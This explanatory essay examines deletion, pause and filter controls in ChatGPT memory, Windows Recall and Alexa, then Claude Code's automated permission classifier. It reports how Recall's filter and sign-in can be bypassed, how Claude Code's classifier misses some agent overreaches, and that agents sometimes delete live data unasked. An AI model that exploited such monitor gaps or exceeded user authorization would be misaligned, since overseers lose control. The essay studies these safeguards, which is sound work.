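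An audit like Jarin and colleagues' could not have detected this, because it tests only what the product can recall. ChatGPT might have been unable to recall the caterer's diagnosis while OpenAI still kept the chat in a separate store.

### What the right to erasure requires

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to erasure, or "right to be forgotten". An organization must erase someone's personal data "without undue delay" if she asks and one of several grounds applies. For example, the organization may no longer need the data for its original purpose, or she may have withdrawn her consent and the organization has no other legal basis for using the data. It generally has one month to respond, which it can extend by two more for complex requests. If a product still recalled the data after 48 hours, as in the audit, that would therefore not by itself prove a breach.

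The right has exceptions for data that an organization needs for legal claims or that EU or national law requires it to keep. An American court order is not EU law, and it is debatable whether the exception for legal claims covers the chats of millions of people with no connection to a lawsuit. The October agreement avoided much of this problem by leaving out European chats. In the United States, deletion rights depend largely on the state. California law grants a right to deletion, with its own exceptions.

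Chatbot controls may delete less than an erasure request requires. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" would not satisfy a valid request, because it leaves every copy in place. Jarin and colleagues want regulators to require "functional deletion", meaning that a product can no longer retrieve deleted information or use it in its answers and actions. This would help users, and outsiders could test it. However, ChatGPT could have passed such a test while OpenAI kept copies for the court, so functional deletion cannot replace erasure. Deleting a memory also does not undo training if the company has already trained a model on the conversation. The UK's data protection regulator acknowledged in draft guidance that erasure might require retraining or deleting the model.

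### How people think memory works

Users can't use these controls well if they misunderstand what the controls act on. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China, most of them students, about ChatGPT's memory. Some thought it lasted for only one conversation. Others believed their chats went straight into the model's training data. Others thought the system summarized what they said and stored the important points, which is closest to how saved memories work. Many admitted they didn't know, including an AI researcher who had never used the feature.

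These beliefs affect what people disclose. Someone who thinks closing the window clears the memory may mention an illness she would otherwise have kept to herself, while a person who thinks every chat becomes training data may avoid a useful feature or see no point in deleting anything.

Several people doubted that deleting a memory really removed the data. One of Zhang and colleagues' participants could delete a memory in the app but was "skeptical whether it will be deleted from their database". In *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026), a study of people who use AI companions, one participant was sure that the provider kept a copy. Others felt more in control, especially of how the companion perceived them. Both views can be right, since suppressing a memory doesn't delete it. The doubts about deletion look reasonable after the 2025 court order.

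For *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States and found that people could value an assistant's memory and resent it at the same time. Seven were glad that an assistant could remember their needs, because it saved them from repeatedly explaining a disability. But the information also turned up where it didn't belong. One man had told an assistant that caregivers prepared things for him in the morning. From then on, whenever it suggested a glass of water before bed, it reminded him to have them loosen the cap on the bottle. He gave up correcting it and scrolled past the reminders.

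### Finer controls or exclusion by default

Many participants in these studies asked for more control. Zhang and colleagues' participants wanted to approve memories before the system saved them, sort them into categories, set them to expire and see which ones had shaped an answer. For *Before Bringing It Up*, Guo, He and Quan (2026) interviewed 14 users of AI companions and virtual characters. One wanted the companion to ask before each use of a memory, while others stressed being able to inspect, correct and delete what it stored.

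More settings also mean more decisions. When Taheri and colleagues suggested letting users choose for each message whether the assistant should remember it, four of the eight people who discussed the idea rejected it. One said he couldn't know in advance when a fact would be relevant. Another participant thought that controls over what passes between sessions would "probably be overwhelming", although she still wanted a way to make the assistant forget certain health symptoms. A third cared only about who could open his account. Zhang and colleagues themselves warn that finer controls can cause privacy fatigue, in which people tire of privacy choices and stop making them carefully.

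Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *What should AI forget?*, propose making most of these decisions in advance. They collected 179 incidents from 146 people who had told an AI assistant something and later wanted it forgotten. They drew up 15 categories from these incidents, including health, finances, emotional vulnerability and negative self-image. Their prototype, FENCE, protects all 15 by default, and users can switch off any they don't need. When a message falls into a protected category, the assistant can still use it to answer, but the conversation stays out of memory and disappears after 24 hours unless the user decides otherwise.

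The researchers had 15 people try FENCE and a conventional memory manager. With the conventional version, only three found the memory management page without help, even though their task was to deal with information they didn't want remembered. Seven asked the assistant to forget it instead. With FENCE, median trust rose from 3 to 4, and participants had a clearer idea of what the system would remember. Reported mental effort did not fall significantly. All 15 had previously wanted an AI to forget something, so they were a receptive audience. Their ratings also measure perceived control rather than whether the protection works over months of use.

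On a benchmark of 1,300 messages, the model FENCE uses missed about 18% of the sensitive labels that a majority of three researchers had assigned, and about 32% of the labels it did assign were wrong. Someone who trusts the default and stops checking may never notice what it missed. Overprotection also causes problems. One participant pointed out that a novelist would want the assistant to remember a character's traumatic past. He also objected that one sensitive message could exclude a long-running chat full of unrelated context.

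If memory excludes health information by default, disabled users could again have to repeat it in each conversation. They could switch off protection for the whole category, but a wheelchair user might want an assistant to remember the wheelchair and forget a skin complaint. A single setting for all health information can't do both, which is the best argument for finer controls. Rewording messages is no better. Dash and colleagues built a tool that turns "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a general question about ways to quit. This keeps the habit out of memory, but it also removes a detail the assistant could use to tailor its advice.

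On balance, excluding sensitive information by default is safer, as long as users can make exceptions for individual facts. Someone who wants the assistant to remember that she uses a wheelchair has a reason to say so and will notice if it forgets, while someone who doesn't know that ChatGPT has saved her diagnosis has no reason to open the settings. Exclusion also makes users less reliant on deletion, which the audit found unreliable at least in the short term. But exclusion would not stop a company from keeping the original chat for its own purposes or under a court order.

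The default would also need independent testing. OpenAI's rules already excluded health details by default unless users asked for them to be remembered, but more than a third of the people in Dash and colleagues' study still had health information in their stored memories.

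## Windows Recall and Alexa: pausing, reviewing and deleting recordings

A chatbot's memory mostly comes from what the user typed or connected. Recorders also collect material that nobody chose to disclose, such as what is on a laptop's screen or what someone says to a smart speaker. Windows Recall, Microsoft's tool for searching past screen activity, and Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, both let users stop recording and review and delete what was recorded. The most serious problems with both products were in parts of the system that these controls did not cover.

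### How Recall works

Recall runs on Copilot+ PCs, Windows computers with a chip for AI tasks. While it is on, it saves snapshots, still images of the screen, every few seconds, according to GeekWire's *One year after its rocky launch, Microsoft's Windows Recall still raises security* (2026). It does not record audio or continuous video. Software on the PC reads the text in each snapshot and converts text and images into vectors, lists of numbers that let users search by meaning. A search for "red barn" can then find a picture of one. Users can also scroll back along a timeline and reopen a website or document they had open then.

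At one snapshot every five seconds, Recall would take up to 120 during ten minutes spent reading test results on a clinic's website. Microsoft's *Privacy and control over your Recall experience* explains that the PC analyzes the snapshots itself, without an internet connection, and that Recall does not send them to Microsoft.

### What each Recall control covers

Recall saves nothing until the user turns on snapshots, and each person with an account on the PC has to do this separately. On a work computer, an administrator can block snapshots but cannot turn them on for an employee.

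The Windows Recall icon in the system tray, the row of small icons on the taskbar, changes to show whether Recall is saving snapshots, paused or filtering. Users can pause Recall from this icon, which stops new snapshots but doesn't delete old ones.

**App and website filters.** Users can list apps and websites that Recall should not capture, but they can't add an app before installing it. Website filters work in Edge, Firefox, Opera and Chrome, but only for the tab in the foreground. According to Microsoft's *Filtering apps, websites, and sensitive information in Recall*, a filtered site's name can still appear in a row of open tabs or in the browser's history, and its content can appear inside another page. Recall also skips private windows in these browsers and in others based on Chromium, the code behind Chrome.

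Recall's sensitive-information filter is on by default. It prevents Recall from saving a snapshot when it detects passwords, national ID numbers or credit card numbers. Microsoft says the filter "helps reduce" the storage of such details, which is not a guarantee that none will be saved.

**Retention limits.** Users can keep Recall snapshots for 30, 60, 90 or 180 days, or indefinitely, and can cap the disk space the snapshots use. Microsoft's *Manage your Recall snapshots and disk space* lists a default cap of 150 GB on a PC with 1 TB of storage. When Recall reaches the cap, it deletes the oldest snapshots first. Recall had no default time limit, but in 2025 Microsoft began testing a 90-day default on new PCs.

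Recall users can delete a single snapshot, all snapshots from a particular app, website or period (the past hour, day, week or 30 days), or the whole collection.

Suppose the caterer reads about her celiac disease on her clinic's website and then remembers that Recall is on. She can delete every snapshot of the site and add it to the filter list. But if she also read an email from the clinic in a mail app, snapshots of the email stay in the timeline until she finds and deletes them too.

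### Why Microsoft rebuilt Recall

Microsoft planned most of these controls from the start. Its *Introducing Copilot+ PCs*, published on May 20, 2024, promised that users could pause Recall from the system tray, filter apps and websites, and delete individual snapshots or time ranges. The company wrote, "You are always in control with privacy you can trust". Recall was due to launch as a preview on June 18.

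It did not launch on that date. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont, a former Microsoft employee, reported that Recall kept its database in plain text, as The Register's *Tested* (2025) recounts. Microsoft had originally planned to have Recall on by default, as Tom's Guide's *Microsoft Recall gets a total recall* confirms. On June 7, Microsoft announced that snapshots would be off by default, that users would have to sign in to see their timeline, and that it had encrypted the search index. Six days later, in an addition to *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024), Microsoft dropped the broad launch and limited the preview to the Windows Insider Program, whose members test unfinished versions of Windows. Recall reached Copilot+ PC owners outside the program in April 2025, still labeled a preview.

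| | Announced in May 2024 | Released in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pause, app and website filters, deletion | Yes | Yes |
| Default | On | Off until the user turns it on |
| Sensitive-information filter | Not mentioned | On by default |
| Search index | Plain text | Encrypted |
| Opening the timeline | No separate sign-in mentioned | Face, fingerprint or PIN |
| Uninstalling Recall | Not mentioned | Yes |

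The pause button, filters and delete options control what Recall records and how long it keeps the record, but not who can read it. A program that could open the plain-text database could have read the user's history without opening Recall. Users could have limited the damage only by recording or keeping less.

That protection had to come from the design of the system. According to Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024), the rebuilt Recall encrypts every snapshot. It decrypts them only inside an enclave, a sealed-off area of the computer's memory, after the user signs in with her face, fingerprint or PIN through Windows Hello. A security chip in the PC protects the encryption keys, and neither administrators nor other people with accounts on the computer can use them. The user sees only the request to sign in, so she has to rely on Microsoft and outside researchers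 to tell her whether the protection works.

Turning Recall off by default also kept it from recording people who never think about the setting, which the buttons could not do. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people who buy a Copilot+ PC, 100 want Recall and would turn it on, 100 object to it and would turn it off, and 800 never think about it. Recall records 900 of them if it is on by default and 100 if it is off by default. The pause button is the same in both cases, but when Recall is on by default, those 800 people would need to learn that they were being recorded before they had any reason to press it.

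In practice, the gap is probably smaller. The Register found that setup on many new PCs includes a screen encouraging the owner to enable Recall, and some of the 800 will accept just to get through setup. An opt-in protects inattentive people only to the extent that the screen makes it easy to decline.

It also protects only the person who is asked. *Should you disable Microsoft Recall in 2025?*, a blog post by the security company Kaspersky, points out that Recall will store photos and videos meant for one-time viewing if just one person in a conversation uses it. The sender has no toggle or tray icon and cannot delete the snapshot.

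The option to uninstall Recall matters less than the other changes, but it helps people who don't trust the off switch. Uninstalling leaves much less to go wrong than turning off snapshots, which keeps Recall on the computer and depends on the toggle working.

### Testing the sensitive-information filter

Microsoft added the sensitive-information filter during the rebuild. In December 2024, Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Recall screenshots credit cards and Social Security numbers* found that the filter worked on two shopping sites but not elsewhere. Recall captured a credit card number typed into Notepad, even with the words "Capital One Visa" beside it.

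The Register's test in August 2025 had better results. The filter caught much of the financial data, some passwords and most Social Security numbers. But small changes to the screen could defeat it:

| On the screen | What the filter kept out | What Recall captured |
|---|---|---|
| Credit card form | The number, when the form had payment labels | The number, expiration date and security code, after the tester removed labels such as "Enter payment info" |
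| Passwords in a text file | A list with the words "username" and "password" | A list without those words |
| Social Security number | All but the first three digits, after "My SS#:" | Every digit, after "Soc:" |
| Passport photo | The photo in full view | The photo partly covered by another window |
| Bank account | The page with the account number | The balance and a list of deposits |

These cases suggest that the filter relies heavily on nearby words. That would make it less reliable for private notes, because people have little reason to label a list of passwords they keep for themselves. The cases were hand-picked and run on one laptop, so they don't show how often the filter fails in ordinary use.

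The name "Filter sensitive information" could also mislead people. The filter looks for credentials and identifying numbers, but a user might expect it to cover a diagnosis or a search for a divorce lawyer. The Register observed that the filter cannot identify which pages in someone's browsing history could harm them.

Users can roughly test Recall's filter by putting an invented card number on the screen and searching for it later, but the result applies only to that layout. Someone who tests a clearly labeled number and finds nothing might conclude that the filter works, then open an unlabeled list that it misses.

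### Who else can see the timeline

Encryption and sign-in keep out people who can't prove that they are the user, but a PIN is weak proof. Microsoft describes the PIN as a fallback in case a face or fingerprint sensor breaks. The Register's tester was able to use it even though nothing was broken. He connected to the laptop from a second computer with free remote-access software, typed the PIN at the facial recognition prompt, and could view the entire history.

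This is most dangerous for people who live with someone they fear. Peter Snyder, a privacy researcher at the browser company Brave, told The Register that an abusive partner could use Recall to see that a victim had visited websites offering support or a way to escape. To prevent this, the victim would have to pause Recall before every visit or know in advance which sites to filter. In July 2025, Brave announced that its browser would mark every tab as private, which makes Recall skip them all, so its users don't have to pause Recall or filter sites themselves.

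Attackers can also reach Recall's snapshots through malware. Alexander Hagenah, a Swiss technologist who had already published a tool for extracting them, released a new one, Total Recall Reloaded, in 2026. According to GeekWire, he says any malware running on the PC can copy the screenshots as they pass through memory, without administrator rights. Microsoft's own description of the architecture does not rule out such an attack. The window that displays snapshots runs outside the enclave, and Microsoft classes it as untrusted. Microsoft relies on time limits and limits on repeated requests to reduce what an attacker could take.

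Microsoft maintains that Recall is safe. The rebuilt version is clearly safer than a plain-text database, since an attacker can no longer just copy a readable file. But Hagenah's work suggests that encryption protects stored snapshots better than snapshots the user is viewing, and users can't learn this from the settings page.

### Recall in 2026

GeekWire reported that fewer than 10% of Windows 11 PCs could run Recall by April 2026. Microsoft's support pages still called it a preview in November. In January, Windows Central's *You won* had reported, citing unnamed sources, that Microsoft considered Recall a failure in its current form and was looking for ways to rework it, perhaps under another name. Microsoft has not confirmed this.

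Microsoft has, however, been testing Project Pantheon, an unreleased app also known as Context Vault. *Microsoft's Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs* (Huculak, 2026) explains that, unlike Recall, the app stores only the web pages, files, screenshots and other items a user chooses to save, which the user can then search with AI. TechRadar's *Literally never in my life wanted a tool like Recall* notes that people would have to install the app from the Microsoft Store, whereas Recall is built into Windows. There is no evidence that Project Pantheon will replace Recall.

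Both designs require users to predict what they will want later, but for most people a wrong prediction is less serious with Context Vault. A user who misjudges what she will want to find again has to search for a web page the old way. With Recall, she has to predict what she will want to keep private, and a mistake may leave a medical record in the timeline.

Choosing each item might give Context Vault users more control than Recall users over what is saved, but they might have less control over where it goes afterward. Context Vault's test version can use AI models in the cloud, and it includes a connection that could let other companies' AI tools, such as Claude and Cursor, reach the saved material. Recall analyzes its snapshots on the PC.

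### Alexa's voice history

Alexa starts recording when it detects its wake word, usually "Alexa", and makes an audio file and a text transcript. In the Alexa app, users can open their voice history, read the transcripts, and play or delete the audio. They might find, for example, that a speaker was activated by mistake and recorded part of a private conversation.

The closest equivalent to Recall's pause is the microphone button on Amazon's Echo speakers. Pressing it turns off the microphones until someone presses it again, and a red light shows that they are off. Guests can see the light too, whereas Recall gives the other people in a video call no such signal. But with the microphones off, nobody can use the speaker by voice, and the button does not affect recordings that Amazon already has.

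Users depended on the delete button for those recordings. Amazon told them they could "view, hear, and delete" their recordings at any time. In 2023, the Department of Justice filed a complaint on behalf of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, alleging that this was untrue. According to the FTC, Amazon deleted recordings from some locations but kept transcripts elsewhere that it could use to develop products.

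The case centered on children, more than 800,000 of whom had their own Alexa profiles with a name, birth date and gender. Amazon kept their recordings indefinitely unless a parent asked it to delete them. The complaint alleged that even after such a request, Amazon kept transcripts that it could link to the child's account. US law requires companies to delete the personal data of children under 13 when a parent asks, and to keep it no longer than reasonably necessary even if no parent asks. The FTC argued that Amazon had a commercial reason to keep the recordings, because children speak differently from adults and their voices were valuable for training Alexa.

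The Department of Justice described the deletion failures more narrowly, saying they happened "on some occasions", so Amazon may have handled many requests as promised. Amazon settled without a court ruling on the allegations. It had to pay a $25 million penalty, delete inactive child profiles, and tell users about the case and its retention and deletion practices. The order also barred Amazon from creating or improving products with voice or location data that users had asked it to delete.

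In the cases the complaint describes, when a parent deleted a child's recording, it disappeared from the voice history, but Amazon kept a copy of the words. The parent could not have discovered this from the history, which also didn't show who had access. The FTC says that for at least a year, 30,000 Amazon employees could reach users' voice recordings, and many of them had no work-related need to.

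Logs can even become a reason to keep data. Amazon said it kept children's recordings partly so that parents could review them. This is reasonable up to a point, since parents can't check a recording that no longer exists. But the further back the log goes, the more recordings there are to leak or misuse. A time limit would resolve most of this conflict, because parents have little use for a song request made four years ago.

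### The setting Amazon withdrew

From 2021, some Echo owners could turn on "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", which processed requests on the speaker and kept the audio off Amazon's servers, so they did not have to trust Amazon to delete it. BGR's *You Can No Longer Stop Alexa From Sending Voice Recordings To Amazon* reports that Amazon ended the setting on March 28, 2025, because new generative AI features rely on the processing power of its cloud.

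Amazon moved anyone who took no action to another setting, "Don't save recordings". With this setting, Amazon receives the audio, which it never did under the similarly named old one, and users depend on the company not to keep it. Amazon had settled a case about deletion less than two years earlier, but the 2023 order gives it a strong legal reason to keep its promise this time.

Few people were in a position to object when Amazon removed the setting. SlashGear's *Amazon's New Policy Change Might Make You Throw Out Your Alexa Device* describes it as relatively little known and says Amazon did not publicly announce the change. According to Popular Science's *Alexa is about to send everything you tell it to Amazon*, the March 14 emails apparently went only to people who had the setting turned on. Emailing only those people makes sense as customer service, but an owner who had assumed she could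 switch to local processing one day would not have heard that the option was gone.

The change prepared the way for Alexa+, the version of the assistant built on generative AI. Amazon announced it with individual voice recognition, calendar scheduling and shopping, and included it in Prime subscriptions. The Conversation's *Everything you say to an Alexa speaker will be sent to Amazon* (2025) notes that refusing to let Amazon save recordings disables personalization, so people who refuse lose some of these features. Some loss is unavoidable, because a speaker can't learn to recognize a voice without keeping some information about it. But for simple requests such as timers, local processing might have let people choose the more private setting without losing anything.

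### Foresight and unread logs

A pause button is most useful when the user knows that something sensitive is coming. She can pause Recall before she opens her tax return, or turn off the Echo's microphones before a call with her lawyer. But many sensitive moments are unexpected. A clinic's message may appear while she is working on a menu, or someone may say a word that sounds like "Alexa" during an argument in the kitchen. The device may already have captured the message or part of the argument before she thinks to pause it.

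With filters, she doesn't have to remember each time, but she still has to think of the right app or website beforehand. The safest choice is to filter the whole browser, which, as The Register points out, makes Recall close to useless. Deletion is the only one of these controls that works after an unexpected recording, but she has to notice the recording, and the company or the software has to erase every copy.

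A log could help people notice what was recorded, if they read it. Good figures on how many users open their voice history are scarce, but the number is probably small. Most participants in Xu and colleagues' study did not find a chatbot's memory page without help. Reading a voice history is also tedious. A household that makes 20 requests a day creates 7,300 entries a year, nearly all about music, timers and the weather.

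The log may reassure people anyway. A parent who knows she could listen to every recording may feel in control, and may worry less about the speaker in her child's bedroom than she would if there were no history. She then trusts the speaker because its recordings can be checked, although nobody in the house has checked them.

Amazon also told Alexa app users that they could delete their location data. According to the FTC, the company discovered in early 2018 that this deletion was failing, first took corrective action in September 2019, and did not fully control the problem until early 2022. For about four years, even a diligent user could have deleted the data, seen it disappear from the app, and had no way to learn that Amazon still had a copy.

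## Claude Code: from permission prompts to automated review

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software, asked users for permission before almost every change. In 2026, Anthropic concluded that many people were approving these requests out of habit, and had a second AI model answer them instead.

### Asking before every change

By default, Claude Code originally asked for permission before every file edit and every shell command. A shell command is a typed instruction to the computer that can do anything from listing a folder to erasing a disk. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) describes this default as "purposefully conservative". Users could not start a large task and walk away, because the agent would soon stop and wait for an answer.

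Users could reduce the number of prompts in several ways. They could let Claude edit project files without asking but still require approval for most commands. They could run commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a command can reach, though a sandbox takes work to configure. They could write standing rules, such as one that always allows a particular test command. They could also turn off nearly all prompts with the `--dangerously-skip-permissions` option.

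Many users chose the less careful options. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users had used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands. These rules often covered all commands that run Python or a similar programming language. Such a rule permits almost anything, though it looks limited, because a Python program can delete or upload files.

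Some people who chose "Always Allow" probably never meant to give a general permission. *Options, Not Clicks*, a 2026 paper on permission design, reports that 13 of 16 participants in a user study used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully. In the conventional design the paper tested, "Always Allow" gave unrestricted permission to use a tool, so a click meant to dismiss one prompt could also approve every later request to use that tool.

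### Approved commands and rejected plans

Users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026. In August, Anthropic put the figure at 97%. But when Claude presented a plan for a whole task, users rejected it 39% of the time.

A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfectly careful user will approve 99.9% of commands. A user who rejects a plan can choose "No, keep planning" and tell Claude what to change, so many plan rejections were probably requests for a different approach rather than signs of caution. Still, people rejected plans 13 times as often as commands, which suggests that they were at least reading the plans.

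Users can judge a plan more easily than a request to approve a single command. A plan describes the work in ordinary language before Claude has changed anything, when corrections are still easy. Command requests interrupt the work, often after dozens of similar ones. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) ranks plans and previews of file changes as the most informative things an agent can show for approval, and a raw one-line command as the least informative.

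A command may reveal almost nothing about its effects. One example in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) is "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. In the paper's analysis of 290 incident reports, weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of the reports, users had let the agent proceed without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information for an informed choice.

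Developers who carefully review an agent's code do not necessarily review its actions as carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for the others was 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who inspected diffs, which show what changed in a file, were more careful about four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

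The survey also suggests why people object to plans. The most common reason for stepping in, chosen by 65% of developers, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34% had stepped in because of a risky or destructive command. A plan can expose a misunderstanding, but it does not list every command that will follow. For example, a plan to "remove old test orders" may look sensible and still lead to a command that deletes real orders.

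### How automated review works

Anthropic released auto mode, its version of automated review, as a preview on March 24, 2026. A separate classifier model handles most of the permission requests that would otherwise go to the user.

Suppose a developer who maintains the caterer's ordering website asks Claude Code to clear out old test orders. According to Anthropic's documentation, each action goes through the following checks until one of them settles the matter:

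1. Claude Code looks for a standing rule that covers the action. A deny rule blocks it, an ask rule brings up a prompt, and a narrow allow rule usually lets it through. Auto mode ignores allow rules broad enough to permit almost anything, such as a rule for all Python commands.
2. Actions that only read information go ahead, and so do edits to files in the project. There are exceptions for sensitive files, including Claude Code's own settings.
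3. The classifier reviews almost everything else, including most shell commands. Its first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans toward blocking. If the first stage objects, a second stage reasons through the case before deciding.

Claude could therefore read the website's code and edit a page without review. If Claude tried to delete orders from the live database, the command would go to the classifier, which should block it unless the developer had clearly asked for the deletion.

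The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's written instructions and most of the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier commands. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that they cannot sway the classifier toward a bad decision. Leaving out the results protects the classifier from hostile text in files and web pages, but it also removes useful facts. If the agent looks up a job number and then tries to cancel that job, the classifier may not have the information to determine whose job it is.

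When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives a reason and an instruction to find a safer way without trying to get around the block. The user sees a notification and can approve the action from a list of recently blocked ones. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Automated review resumes once the user approves the action. If nobody is available to answer during a session, the blocked action does not run and Claude keeps working.

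Claude Code separately handles commands that would delete something as important as the user's whole home folder. In a terminal, it normally asks the user directly and refuses the command if she doesn't respond within two minutes.

### How often the classifier is wrong

A classifier can block harmless actions or allow harmful ones, and reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. In its March post, Anthropic reported the effect of adding the slower second stage:

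| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, in 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Harmful actions allowed, among 52 real overreaches | 6.6% | 17% |
| Harmful actions allowed, among 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage made the system far less annoying, but it more than doubled the share of overreaches that got through. The 17% figure is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

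In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as authorized by the user. For instance, if a user asks Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), the classifier might treat this as permission to overwrite the project's earlier history, which the request does not clearly give.

An independent test shows how much the classifier's decisions depend on what users say. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks, such as canceling jobs and deleting old files, and deliberately left the limits of many requests unclear. The classifier allowed 13 of 24 actions that the test did not permit and blocked 19 of 52 that it did. When the researchers resubmitted the same 24 actions in later experiments,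 the classifier allowed 10 one time and 16 another, so its decision in an unclear case may depend partly on chance.

These results look worse than Anthropic's, but the test was harder in an unusual way. Across the three products that Yang and colleagues studied, 132 of 143 forbidden actions broke rules that appeared nowhere in the request or in the agent's earlier findings, and no classifier can reliably apply a rule it has never received. A real user who reads the permission prompt has an advantage over any automated reviewer, because she might know that she meant only her own files.

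She can pass on much of this advantage by stating her limits at the start. When the researchers added a sentence saying, for example, whose files Claude could delete and in which environment, the classifier's misses fell from 16 of 24 to two, and the share of permitted actions it blocked fell from 42% to 2%. Claude itself also improved, attempting no forbidden actions in a new run of all 128 tasks with the limits stated. However, the researchers took these sentences from the test's answer key, and most users would leave something out.

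### A planted dangerous command

To compare the classifier with people, Anthropic recruited 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor. In each session, which took place in a test environment, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, so approving it did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not that the study was about what they approved.

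Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how often only one of them caught the danger, which is enough to work out the full comparison:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

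A human check on top of automated review would have added very little. The classifier stopped 937 commands and allowed 116. People would have stopped six of those 116, raising the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. In practice, people would also have to answer all the harmless prompts to gain that 0.6 of a percentage point.

People refused 14.6% of the commands the classifier blocked but only six of the 116 it missed (5.2%). If people's mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 and been more useful as a second reviewer. Perhaps the commands the classifier missed also looked more acceptable to people.

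Testers refused the dangerous command about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. One would expect this decline from approval fatigue, but even early in a session, about 83% of testers approved the command. Showing fewer prompts might therefore help somewhat, but it would not make most people reliable reviewers.

### How far to trust the comparison

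Anthropic commissioned the study, chose which results to publish, and benefits if people accept automated review. The company reports that its Team and Enterprise customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more sets of code changes. The announcement does not list the planted commands or identify who chose them. If they closely resembled the examples in the classifier's own instructions, the 89% figure would be too high.

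The testers also had little to lose. A developer has a strong reason to stop a command that would erase her own database, while someone in a vendor's test environment may assume that nothing there matters. This lack of real consequences probably influenced the testers more than knowing that they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful. The 13.6% may therefore underestimate how often developers would refuse such a command in their own projects, although a gap of 75 percentage points is wide enough to remain even if the underestimate is large.

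The decline over a session is harder to interpret. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized the position of the dangerous prompt. If it didn't, people who clicked through quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts, and they might have approved the dangerous command wherever it appeared.

The study also didn't measure how often the classifier blocked harmless commands, so a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic's March figure of 0.4% suggests that this one rarely blocks harmless work, but that figure is based on actions from the company's own employees.

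Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. The company had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. However, users chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. That would produce more harm in manual sessions even if manual approval were as safe as auto mode.

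The flagging could also create a difference by itself. In a hypothetical example, each mode has 10,000 sessions, and 20 in each contain serious harm. The safety system flags 317 manual sessions and 833 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones. Serious harm then appears in 6.3% of flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions, although the modes are equally safe. Nothing suggests this happened, but only random assignment, or at least figures for all sessions, could rule it out.

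Automated review is probably better than a typical user's approval habits, but it may not be better than a careful person who knows the project. Anthropic wrote in March that for someone who reviews every action carefully, auto mode was "arguably a regression".

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, written the day after Anthropic announced the change, Willison (2026) largely accepted the case against constant prompts and agreed that "confirmation fatigue is real". But he pointed out that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about attacks through material that an agent reads. He preferred to find ways of running agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

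The 11% of dangerous actions that the classifier misses matters more as agents take more actions. Suppose an agent attempts ten dangerous actions over a year and the classifier has an 89% chance of blocking each one independently. The chance that it blocks all ten is 0.89 to the tenth power, or about 31%. A sandbox with no access to the live database would protect the caterer's orders even when the classifier made a mistake. Claude Code users can combine the two, but somebody then has to configure the sandbox, and many people skipped it because of that work.

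### Why people approve, and what happens when they refuse

Interviews suggest that people often approve prompts for reasons that have little to do with the requested action. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners, then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests, and said there were too many to go through. Another often approved requests without much thought in the rush to finish something.

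In the survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them, and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Respondents were probably less careful than they reported, since people tend to overstate their diligence. 76.6% said they checked more carefully when a request involved writing, deleting or gaining higher privileges, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected.

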